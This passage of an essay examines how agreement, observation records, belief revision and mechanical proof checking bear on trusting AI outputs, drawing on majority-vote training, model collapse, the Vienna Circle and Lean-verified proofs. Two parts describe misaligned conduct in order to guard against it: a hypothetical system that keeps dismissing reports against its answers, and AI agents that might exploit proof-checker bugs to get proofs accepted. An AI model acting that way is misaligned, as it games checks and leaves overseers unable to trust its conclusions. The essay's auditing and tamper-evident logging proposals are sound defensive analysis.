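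They then reversed similar shares of the rewards by a single rule, penalizing the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones. The cosine fell to 0.773 with 10 per cent reversed and 0.287 with 20 per cent. At about 30 per cent it was −0.129, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from correct answers. The majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5 per cent of responses, and its errors were about as unrelated to one another as those of a random reward.

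An experiment by Rahman and colleagues partly supports this. They replaced correct answers in the training data with each model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70 per cent of the answers were wrong, but Llama models did worse once half were wrong.

### What the cancellation result leaves open

Wilson and colleagues describe their result as local, meaning that it concerns the direction of a single change to the weights. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, the version trained on reference answers still did better than the version trained on votes. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the model's majority answer was right 74.7 per cent of the time before training, 77.2 per cent after training on votes and 84.5 per cent after training on reference answers. Accuracy on single answers rose by similar amounts, 23.7 percentage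 points with votes and 26.2 with reference answers, so training on votes mostly made the model give its usual best answer more reliably.

The experiment covered only this one model, with two training runs for each kind of reward. Qwen models can also improve under rewards that have nothing to do with correctness, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the votes. Over the nine steps examined, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

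Wilson and colleagues' runs may also have been too short to reach a collapse. They covered 5,120 questions (20 steps of 256), compared with 6,400 to 9,600 (400 to 600 steps of 16) in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but Wilson and colleagues did see the randomness of their model's responses rise sharply after step 15 and did not study what followed. Their theory fits the collapse well enough, because a model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every question.

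They also needed reference answers to show that the votes didn't share the same errors. They define a vote's error as the difference between the change it produces and the change the reference answer would produce. Without reference answers, nobody can calculate what share of the votes are wrong or how closely their errors align. A developer who relies on errors cancelling out is therefore relying on an earlier external check, or on a guess that the new questions resemble the old ones. A representative sample of questions may be enough for the check.

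Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to do worse where the same misconception affects many questions. This could happen in drug safety. If trials routinely exclude frail patients, a model may underestimate the danger of hundreds of drug combinations for the same reason. Those errors would push the weights in the same direction, and a larger batch would not remove them.

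The pharmacist also can't learn much about one answer from the cancellation of errors. Cancellation can make a future version of the model more accurate on average even when the most common answer to today's question is wrong.

### Training on a model's own text

Developers can also train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, without any vote or reward. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that when each generation learned only from the previous generation's output, rare content disappeared first and the models grew steadily worse, which is usually called model collapse.

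Chance alone can start the process. Suppose 1 document in 100 mentions a rare drug interaction, and a developer trains a new model on 100 documents that follow the same pattern. There is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the interaction. If so, the new model has no way to learn about it, and neither do any later models trained only on its output. If some of them do mention it, it could still be lost in the same way in the next generation. The models would agree more and more about which drugs are safe, because the exceptions would have dropped out of their training data.

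Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping a tenth of the original data in each generation's training set greatly reduced the damage. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data at each generation with adding the new data to it. Replacing the old data led towards collapse, but adding to it did not. In a simple mathematical model of the second approach, the error stayed below a fixed limit however many generations followed.

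The original documents preserve the report of the rare interaction, but also old mistakes. Accumulation keeps a model tied to what people wrote, which is only as reliable as their observations. Shafayat and colleagues also say it is unclear how far these findings apply to training with rewards, where a model doesn't simply learn to copy its own text.

### What agreement can do for coherentism

Coherentism holds that beliefs gain justification by supporting one another. The model that answered 0 to everything seems to be a decisive counterexample, because its final answers agreed perfectly and were false.

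A coherentist can reasonably reply that giving the same number in answer to unrelated questions is not mutual support, and that the model's output as a whole was badly incoherent because its reasoning contradicted its final answers. The case therefore counts more against using a vote to measure coherence than against coherentism. But this reply doesn't help with a model that has consistently learned a false claim from a widely copied review, because its answers, reasoning and citations could all support one another.

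In the voting arithmetic, if each judge is right only half the time, five matching answers multiply the odds by (0.5/0.5)⁵, which is 1, so they add no more support than a single answer. Agreement adds support only if each answer already has some connection to the truth, and it adds much only if the judges largely make different errors. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made a similar point about witnesses. Several unreliable people who independently tell the same story can make it very credible, but not if they have talked to each other first.

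How well a source's answers fit together does not show whether the source is connected to the truth or whether its errors are shared, because both depend on how the answers relate to the world. Coherentism is therefore mistaken if it means that fit alone is enough. It is right that fit can turn weak support into strong support, and the early gains from majority voting suggest that this sometimes happens in language models.

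None of this requires an infallible source. If 20 independent judges are each right only 60 per cent of the time and all give the same answer, their agreement raises the odds that the answer is right by a factor of more than 3,000.

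## Deciding whether any observation should be beyond revision

Agreement among answers supports a claim only if the answers already have some connection to the world, which usually comes from observation. But observations can be wrong, and making them final would prevent later evidence from correcting them. For decades, chemists treated one table of boiling points as almost final, even though some of its entries were wrong.

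### A boiling-point table that was wrong

Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, the predictions kept disagreeing with a widely used reference database more than 75 years old. Pios first assumed that the model was wrong, but when he checked the original scientific literature, he found that the errors were in the database. The model also exposed a typo in an old paper and inaccurate measurements from century-old studies that modern reference works had copied. Chemists use boiling points to identify substances and to plan processes such as distillation, as Inc. Russia points out, so a wrong entry can mislead people who have no reason to test it.

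Reading the literature can show that an entry doesn't match its source. It takes another measurement to show that the source itself was right.

Reference works often disagree. Chemical Processing's *Plant InSites* compares three major references and finds that more than half of 73 common chemicals have conflicting boiling points, with gaps too large to be explained by rounding. Pios was not the first to find such errors with a model. *Corrected values for boiling points and enthalpies of vaporization of elements* describes using neural networks to detect errors in handbooks, and Qu, Kearsley and colleagues (2022) found that their boiling-point model identified errors in its own training data. Because their model's predictions were typically within 6 degrees, a 5-degree disagreement with a model like that is little reason to suspect an error, but a 50-degree disagreement deserves investigation.

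To see how much a disagreement should count, suppose 1 per cent of a table's entries are wrong, and a model disagrees with 90 per cent of the wrong entries and 5 per cent of the right ones. In a table of 10,000 entries, the model disagrees with 90 of the 100 wrong entries and 495 of the 9,900 right ones. Only about 15 per cent of the 585 disagreements involve wrong entries, so Pios was reasonable to suspect his model first.

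Now suppose a chemist measures one of the disputed boiling points and gets a result that is 20 times more likely if the entry is wrong than if it is right.

| Evidence | Odds that the entry is wrong | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| None yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The model disagrees (odds × 18) | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| The measurement disagrees too (odds × 20) | 360 to 99 | 78% |

The measurement has to be independent of both the table and the model. A language model's answer may not be independent, because *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) reports that frontier models can retrieve boiling points digit for digit. A model that has memorized the table will repeat the table's errors, so its agreement with the table adds no support.

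If the chemist had treated the entry as certain, the odds that it was wrong would have started at zero and stayed there after being multiplied by 18 and then by 20. The chemist would have had to blame the model, then the thermometer, and then every other thermometer that gave the same result.

### The protocol-sentence debate

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active in the 1920s and 1930s, argued about whether science rests on observation reports that nobody may revise. They called these reports protocol sentences. Rudolf Carnap wrote that protocol sentences require no verification. Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, replied that they are factual statements like any others and that scientists may sometimes have to discard them.

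In Neurath's view, a complete protocol sentence names the observer several times and places one report inside another. His example is Otto's protocol at 3:17, which records that at 3:16 Otto said to himself that at 3:15 there was a table in the room perceived by Otto. The inner reports are factual statements but not protocol sentences on their own. Writing the full report already takes some interpretation, if only to identify Otto and the table, so it is not raw material that precedes all theory.

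Neurath then imagines a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand, Kalon writes that he saw only a table in the room at 3:16, and with his right, that he saw only a bird. Scientists can't accept both reports, even if nobody can tell which to drop. Neurath asks why they should not also drop a report that conflicts, less obviously, with a large body of laws and other reports. When a new sentence conflicts with those they already accept, they can either reject it or accept it and change the rest. He compares them to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea and can never take it apart in dry dock and start again.

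Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, thought that science would lose its connection to the world if statements only had to agree with one another. A consistent fairy tale would then be as true as a chemistry textbook. There are also many ways to remove a contradiction, and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. Schlick says he would never abandon his own observation statements, even if every book and teacher contradicted them.

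Schlick has in mind statements like "Here now blue", made at the moment of seeing. Words such as "here" and "now" get their meaning from pointing at something present. He infers that understanding such a statement requires comparing it with the facts, and so seeing that it is true. He calls these statements "confirmations" and considers them absolutely certain.

But the certainty doesn't last. Once Schlick writes that M. S. perceived blue on a certain day in April 1934, he has made a different statement, which a slip of the pen, a lapse of memory or a printing error could make false. He accepts that every written protocol is a hypothesis. A confirmation settles whether a prediction has come true and then is gone, so nothing can be based on it. Everything in a database is written down, so even Schlick, the most determined defender of certain observations in this debate, gives no reason to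 make a database entry unrevisable.

In *On Protocol Sentences*, first published in German in 1932, Carnap (1987) treats his disagreement with Neurath as a choice between two ways of setting up the language of science. He imagines a machine that displays numbered discs. Observers notice that discs 1 and 5 appear in heavy rain and discs 2 and 4 in light snow, and they compile a dictionary in which 1 means "it is raining", 4 means "lightly" and 5 means "hard". One day the machine displays 1, 4 and 5 together, which the dictionary translates as both light and heavy rain.

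In Carnap's first kind of language, the discs are signals that lie outside the system of scientific statements. Signals cannot contradict each other, so the contradiction must come from the translation. The observers leave the signals as they are and revise the dictionary or some other hypothesis. In the second kind, which he credits to Neurath, observation reports are ordinary scientific statements that scientists can reject.

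Carnap also describes translating a person's report of rain either as "It is raining" or as a statement that the person's body is in the state that rain normally produces. The second translation is safer because it can be true even when the person has heard only a noise like rain. Similarly, "the thermometer is displaying 96 degrees" is safer than "the liquid is at 96 degrees", though a chemist usually wants to know about the liquid.

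### Stopping a test without declaring it final

Carnap came to prefer a version of the second language that he attributes to Karl Popper. In this version, a test can stop at any statement about a particular place and time. Carnap's example is a pendulum 245.3 centimetres long. According to theory, each swing should take 3.14 seconds. An observer times 20 swings at 63 seconds, or 3.15 seconds each, and counts this as a success for the theory. Someone who doubts the result can check the clock against an observatory's, study how accurately the observer reads a second hand, or even have a physiologist confirm that the observer has no fever. Another check is always possible, but at some point people decide they have done enough.

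Popper agreed with Neurath that scientists should be allowed to reject observation reports, but he wanted rules for doing so, because he thought that without them anyone could save a favourite theory by rejecting any report that contradicted it. He advised scientists to stop testing when they reached statements that are easy to test and on which different investigators readily agree. If someone later doubts one of these statements, testing can resume.

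Popper also held that an experience can cause people to accept a statement, but that only other statements can justify it. This is hard to accept, because if looking at a thermometer gives no support to "the thermometer shows 96", it is unclear why investigators who look and agree on 96 have done better than investigators who agree on 120 without looking.

Wilfrid Sellars gave a better account of how an observation supports a claim. In 1956 he attacked what he called the myth of the given, the idea that some knowledge depends on no other knowledge and can support all the rest. In one of his examples, John sells ties in a shop with new electric lighting. He tells a customer that a tie is green, then takes it outside and finds that it is blue. To report colours reliably, John has to know which lighting shows things in their true colours. Sellars thought a report carries authority if it is a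 reliable sign of what it describes and the person making it knows this. A thermometer reading can therefore justify a claim about a liquid's temperature, but only together with what we know about thermometers, and we could be wrong about that. Sellars thought scientists could question any claim, though never all their claims at once.

W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that experience tests beliefs in groups. When a prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of the beliefs behind it is false. People can keep any statement they like if they change enough of the others, and they can dismiss a conflicting observation as a hallucination. Equally, no statement is immune to revision. Quine later defined an observation sentence as one on which all competent speakers of a language would give the same verdict if they witnessed the same scene. "The thermometer shows 96" comes close to meeting this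 definition, but "the sample is pure" does not. Observation sentences help settle arguments because people can agree on them, but people can still agree on something false.

Carnap's later *Testability and Meaning* treats certainty in much the same way. A statement implies an unlimited number of predictions, so nobody can verify it completely. A few successful tests are often enough for practical purposes, and people then stop testing.

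### What formal theories do with new evidence

The AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, describes how to change a set of beliefs without keeping a contradiction. Let K be everything a system accepts, including whatever follows logically from it, and let K * p be what it accepts after revising K to take in p. The theory's success postulate is

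p ∈ K * p,

which means that the system always accepts the new information. If K implied that p was false, the system first gives up enough of K to remove that implication, and then adds p.

The postulate allows p to be revised later. Suppose a system accepts that a substance boils at 120 degrees and then receives a report that it boils at 96. It must accept 96 and drop 120. If another report tomorrow gives 120 again, it must switch back. The system must always accept the latest report, even if it comes from a broken thermometer.

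Non-prioritised revision allows the system to refuse new information. In one version, someone specifies a set C of credible statements, and the rule is

K ∘ p = K * p if p is in C, and K ∘ p = K if it is not.

This protects the system from nonsense, but if C leaves out all statements that contradict the boiling-point table, the system can never correct the table.

Probability gives a finer choice than accepting or refusing. In strict conditionalization, a person who learns E changes the probability of every hypothesis H to its old probability given E:

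P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E).

Substituting E for H gives P_new(E) = 1, and this probability stays at 1. If F is any later evidence with probability above zero, then P(E | F) = P(E and F) / P(F). Because E is already certain, "E and F" is exactly as probable as F, so the ratio is 1.

The choice of E therefore matters a great deal. If E is "the substance boils at 96 degrees", the person can never correct an error caused by misreading the thermometer, but if E is "the file contains the number 96", they can still conclude that the number is wrong.

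Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that is itself uncertain. If an observation changes the probability of E to q, then

P_new(H) = q × P_old(H | E) + (1 − q) × P_old(H | not-E).

When q is 1, this is strict conditionalization. The rule assumes that the observation changes how probable E is but not how strongly E bears on H.

Suppose the chemist's measurement disagrees with the table 80 per cent of the time when an entry is wrong and 4 per cent of the time when it is right, which gives the ratio of 20 used earlier. The chance that the entry is wrong starts at 15 per cent, as it did after the model's prediction. A clear disagreement raises it to 78 per cent, and a clear agreement lowers it to about 4 per cent. Now suppose the printout is smudged, and the chemist is only 90 per cent sure that it shows a disagreement. The chance becomes 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 70 per cent.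 If the chemist were only 60 per cent sure, it would be about 48 per cent.

C. I. Lewis argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Jeffrey's rule shows how to reason consistently when no evidence is certain. A defender of Lewis can ask where the 90 per cent comes from, and may suspect that the chemist is certain of something more basic, such as how the smudge looks. Jeffrey answered that people often cannot put into words what makes them 90 per cent sure. But the rule places no limits on q, so a system could give a low q to every inconvenient observation.

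Jeffrey's rule also can't lower the probability of a table entry that already has probability 1, because both terms on the right-hand side are then zero for the hypothesis that the entry is wrong. An entry with a probability very slightly below 1 can still be revised. If the chance of an error starts at one in a million, five independent measurements that each multiply the odds of an error by 20 raise that chance to about 76 per cent.

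### Protecting the record and leaving the claim open

A laboratory should not alter its record that thermometer T7 showed 96.2 degrees on 3 March, but it should keep the claim that the substance boils at 96.2 degrees open to correction.

Protecting a record means that nobody can edit or delete the stored text, but nobody has to believe it. If a technician typed 96.2 when the thermometer showed 69.2, the record is wrong about both the thermometer's reading and the substance's temperature. The laboratory should still keep it and add a note of the mistake. This is close to Carnap's first language, in which the observers leave the signals unchanged and revise what they infer from them.

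Suppose that on 9 March a technician tests T7 and finds that it reads 4 degrees too low. The laboratory adds this result to the file and changes its claim about the substance to 100.2 degrees. Because the original readings are still on file, the laboratory can also correct every other T7 reading from that period, and it can go back to 96.2 if the test of T7 turns out to have been faulty. If the technician had replaced 96.2 with 100.2, a colleague might later have added the 4 degrees again.

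Software can protect records of observations by keeping them in a store that accepts new entries but not changes to old ones. Each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. Someone who keeps a copy of the latest code outside the store can then detect tampering. The AI system that draws conclusions from the records should not be allowed to rewrite them, for the same reason that it should not be able to alter the log of changes to its own rules.

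The record also needs enough context to connect it to a claim. Water boils at about 100°C at sea level but at about 97°C when the air pressure is a tenth lower. If the pressure isn't recorded, an accurate reading of 97°C could look like an error.

### Forged, mistaken and missing records

Placing recorded observations beyond revision can protect falsified ones. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a way to test AI judgment with deliberately altered reports of a laboratory experiment that makes adipic acid. In one version, the mass of the product is 4.80 grams instead of 2.20, which is 121 per cent of the maximum the starting material could yield. Acceptable explanations under the protocol include a wet product, leftover salts, contamination and a copying mistake. If the product was wet, the balance really did show 4.80 grams. A laboratory that received such a report would do best to keep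 the number and question the claim that the product was all adipic acid, because deleting the number would remove the clue to what went wrong.

Some alterations are harder to spot than others. A melting point about 18 degrees too low for pure adipic acid stands out to anyone who looks up the right value. A change in the volume of the starting material from 2.75 millilitres to 2.75 litres may be harder to notice, because another ingredient limits how much product can form and the arithmetic can still work out. The main clue is that teaching laboratories don't use litres of this material. A more careful forger would leave no such clue, and the false report could then look exactly like a true one, just as an invented reference can look exactly like a real one.

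Protecting a report from revision helps a little even against forgery, because the forger can't change the report after someone starts asking questions. It helps more if the instrument writes its reading straight to the protected store, because the forger would then have to tamper with the instrument or the sample. Repeating the experiment is still the best test of a suspicious result.

Honest mistakes are probably more common. *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (2026) examines papers on solid electrolytes, materials that carry charge inside some batteries. Of 83 papers on gel electrolytes, 9 gave information in the text that conflicted with a figure, and 3 had ambiguous labels. One paper's text gives a conductivity at 25 degrees, but its graph shows the same value nearer 30, so someone building a database has to decide which temperature to store.

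If a database stores only one of them, readers can't see that decision. It would be better to record that the text gives 25 and the graph shows about 30, and to make the material's conductivity at 25 degrees a separate claim that cites both. An AI system trained on the data could then give the value less weight, and a later reader could check the choice. Pios could find the errors in his database because the original papers still existed. If publishers had quietly updated those papers to match the database, he could not have found the errors by comparing the two.

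Missing records are a more serious problem for this approach, because a file can mislead even when every record in it is genuine, accurate and unaltered. EINPresswire's *From “dark data” to smart labs* (2026) summarizes a journal article by researchers at North China Electric Power University and Tohoku University. The researchers warn that scientists under-report failed experiments, so AI models for materials learn mostly from successes and become overconfident. They want databases to include failures as full records and to store the uncertainty of each value.

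Suppose a substance boils at 96 degrees but the table lists 100. A laboratory measures it 20 times with an imprecise thermometer and discards every result more than 2 degrees from the listed value, assuming those runs went wrong. The three remaining results all support the table. Protecting those three records would not reveal the problem. The laboratory would need to number each run before it starts, so that discarding one leaves a gap in the numbering. It can still exclude a bad run from its average, but it has to keep the result and give a reason. The pharmacist faces the same difficulty with drug trials, since a search of published papers won't turn up an unpublished trial that found serious bleeding.

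### Explaining away bad news

The best argument for making observations unrevisable is that it would stop a system from explaining away evidence against its claims. Quine pointed out that we can keep any claim by revising something else, so a system that can do the same can always blame the observation. A system that maintains that drugs A and B are safe together might respond to a report of serious bleeding by suggesting that the patient had also taken aspirin. It could give the same plausible explanation for every later report, and then no number of reports would change its answer.

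Yet it is hard to find an observation that, if the hospital made it unrevisable, would rule out wrong explanations without also ruling out correct ones. If the fixed statement is "the patient bled", the system can accept it and still blame aspirin. If the fixed statement is "A and B together caused the bleeding", the system can no longer blame aspirin, but the statement goes beyond what anyone observed, and it could force the system into error because some of the patients really will have taken aspirin.

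Protected records achieve much of what the argument requires. In the chemist's table, 1 per cent of entries are wrong, and each independent measurement that contradicts an entry multiplies the odds that the entry is wrong by 20. Without a model's prediction this time, one such measurement raises the chance that the entry is wrong to 17 per cent, so the system can reasonably conclude that the measurement is probably at fault. The important question is what happens to the measurement next.

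| Contradicting measurements | Chance of an error if the system discards each one | Chance of an error if it keeps them all |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 80% |
| 3 | 17% | 99% |

A system that discards each measurement after dismissing it starts again from 1 per cent every time, and could dismiss a hundred without changing its conclusion. If it keeps the measurements, two are enough to make an error likely, assuming they don't share a fault.

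Keeping the records doesn't guarantee that the system will use them properly. It could store every report of bleeding and give each almost no weight. The hospital can limit this by requiring an independent reason for dismissing a report, such as a blood test that found aspirin. Contradicting the system's answer should not count as a reason. The hospital can also hold the accepted observations fixed while it tests a claim, and reopen them afterwards if someone finds a fault.

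The hospital can then look for a pattern in the dismissals. Suppose the system dismissed 30 of 40 reports that counted against its answers and 3 of 60 that supported them. The unfavourable reports might have been less reliable, but a difference that large needs an explanation. Someone who does not know what the system concluded could review a sample of both kinds, with the patients' outcomes hidden, and judge from the remaining details which reports are unreliable. If the reviewer finds about the same share of unreliable reports in each group, the system has been dismissing reports based on whether they support its answers.

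## Checking proofs and programs mechanically

The hospital has to weigh each report of bleeding, and careful people can disagree about how much each one should count. A computer can check some other claims by fixed rules, such as a developer's claim that a dosing program never returns more than 40 milligrams. Checking that claim doesn't require observing any patients.

### What a proof checker does

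A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from stated rules. The proof and the statement being proved must both be written in a formal language, where every symbol has a fixed meaning. The short proof below uses a single rule, which allows anyone who has "A" and "if A then B" to write "B".

1. P (premise)
2. If P then Q (premise)
3. If Q then R (premise)
4. Q (from lines 1 and 2)
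5. R (from lines 4 and 3)

To check line 4, the program confirms that line 1 matches the "if" part of line 2 and that line 4 matches the "then" part. If the author had cited lines 1 and 3 for line 5, the program would have rejected the proof, because the "if" part of line 3 is Q and line 1 is P. The check doesn't depend on what the letters stand for or who wrote the proof.

Lean is the best-known checker in current AI work. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proofs. A proof can come from an unreliable source because the kernel will reject a bad step.

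In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and at about 17 million lines it was far too long for anyone to read. Lean's check of the proof doesn't depend on Claude being reliable. The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, applies the same rules to every file and would reject an invalid step however confident Claude was. The check is therefore not circular, although Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that having one computer mark another's work sounds that way.

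### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a pharmacy wants to prove that it never dispenses more packs of a drug than it has. Let s be the number of packs in stock and d the number dispensed. Someone translates the claim into Lean as

for all natural numbers s and d, 0 ≤ s − d,

and Lean accepts a one-line proof. But the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negative numbers, so Lean defines s − d as 0 whenever d is larger than s. If the pharmacy has 5 packs and dispenses 8, the true difference is −3, but the formal one is 0. The theorem holds for every s and d, including the cases the pharmacy wanted to rule out.

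If the translator had used integers, which include negative numbers, the statement would have been false, with 5 and 8 as a counterexample. The pharmacy would then have seen that it needed to prove instead that its program refuses any request where d is larger than s. The original proof contains no faulty step, and the error came earlier, when a person or a model turned an English sentence into symbols.

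This happens with more ambitious claims too. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) told a Lean forum that he had formalized a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis and verified it "without sorry". In Lean, "sorry" is a keyword that lets an author skip a step, so its absence is a good sign. Within minutes, another user pointed to a line of the code labelled as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Proving a theorem about a placeholder doesn't prove it about the zeta function, even if every step is valid.

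### What still needs trust

Someone who relies on a Lean proof therefore has to trust the statement, its definitions, the axioms and the checker. The checks on Alpöge's proof covered all of these.

The statement was unusually reliable because other people had written it first. Loeffler and Stoll had added a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, more than a year before the proof appeared (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). They also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about prime numbers. A badly wrong definition would probably have blocked that proof, so their success is some evidence that the definitions are right. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), reviewers used two separate comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement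 in Mathlib. A reader who wants to check what the statement means can study a few definitions and let the computer check the 17 million lines.

Axioms are statements that the checker accepts without proof. Lean lets authors add new ones, so an author could add the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. This is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that Alpöge's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

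The checker is software, and Lean has had bugs. A reader of Computational Complexity said they had heard that the remaining bugs are so rare that they seem to appear only in files designed to trigger them. Another reader replied that a swarm of AI agents might find such a bug and exploit it. The concern has some merit, because rewarding a system for getting proofs accepted gives it an incentive to exploit bugs. Most human mathematicians lack that incentive and can't make nearly as many attempts.

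The usual defence against bugs in a proof checker is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reviewers did this with an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This guarantee is limited because those formal proofs rest on their own axioms and also had to be checked. Still, a false theorem would get through only if several separately written programs failed on the same file.

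### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A problem about them is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. The institute set out four versions of this problem. Under statements A and B, motion that starts smooth stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. The fluid's energy stays finite, but its speed grows without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents, running at once on an unreleased model, reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in Lean. OpenAI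 published a paper and the Lean code.

One AI system had therefore translated another's work. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the paper and the code don't contain the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

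The mismatch affects the paper more than the theorem. If the formal statement matches the institute's, a valid Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the paper's proof has gaps. But because of the mismatch, the Lean check provides no evidence that the paper's steps are right, so anyone who wants to reuse them has to check them separately.

Outside mathematicians have been favourable but careful. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence, but included the caveat "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, described the problem as "apparently" settled and the institute's process as deliberately unhurried. The institute's prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at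 least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

As of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem has been settled. It explains that the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had announced another result, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes as stronger than OpenAI's. Soon afterwards, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted that nobody outside the team had yet checked it.

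People can be cautious in this way without doubting the theorem. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* values proofs for both the certainty and the understanding they provide. Lean supplies the certainty, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether statement C is true, but a mathematician who hopes to solve a related problem also needs the understanding.

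### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version could contain issues. The company promised quick corrections and said earlier versions would stay public.

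The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone identified a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 families with a formal version and 216 without.

A human referee can easily miss a sign error, but a checker is good at catching one because a step with the wrong sign normally doesn't follow from the one before. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the collection as one body of verified work, or to let the 42 per cent lend credibility to the rest. Anyone relying on a particular manuscript should find out whether its main theorem has a Lean proof and who has compared the formal statement with the original problem.

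Press reports differ on whether OpenAI's advisory group of outside mathematicians confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI consulted the group about the release, but that the group had not endorsed the findings. The second account fits better with OpenAI's warning about errors.

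Sutherland was sceptical of OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget quotes his advice to treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. A Lean file can't verify that claim, because it contains the proof but no reliable account of how it was found.

### Where the ideas came from

The same limit applies to the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer.

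OpenAI says it started after hearing a rumour that it later connected with the two men, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before the men released it. It first said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Days later, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the two months before the announcement could not have influenced the system, according to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor*.

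Lean would return the same result on the file whichever account is right, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. The dispute does affect the claim that OpenAI's system solved the problem without their help, which people might cite as evidence of what the system can do next. Supporting that claim requires records of the training data and of what the agents read. Computational Complexity observes that mathematicians now use Lean files as time-stamps, but a time-stamp shows only that someone had a proof by a certain date.

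An earlier set of results from Astra raised the same issue in a milder form. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. That is a serious complaint about credit and novelty, but it does not affect whether the proofs are valid.

### Tests and untested cases

People can also prove things about programs. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) gives two examples, proving that a contract written as software limits someone's liability to a certain amount and proving that a set of security policies achieves its purpose "given certain assumptions". Such a proof covers every input that meets the assumptions.

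Most programs come with tests instead. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a dosing program should halve the dose for patients whose kidney function is below 30, and its developer tests it with values of 20 and 60. A program that wrongly halves the dose for patients below 50 passes both tests but gives a patient at 40 half the intended dose.

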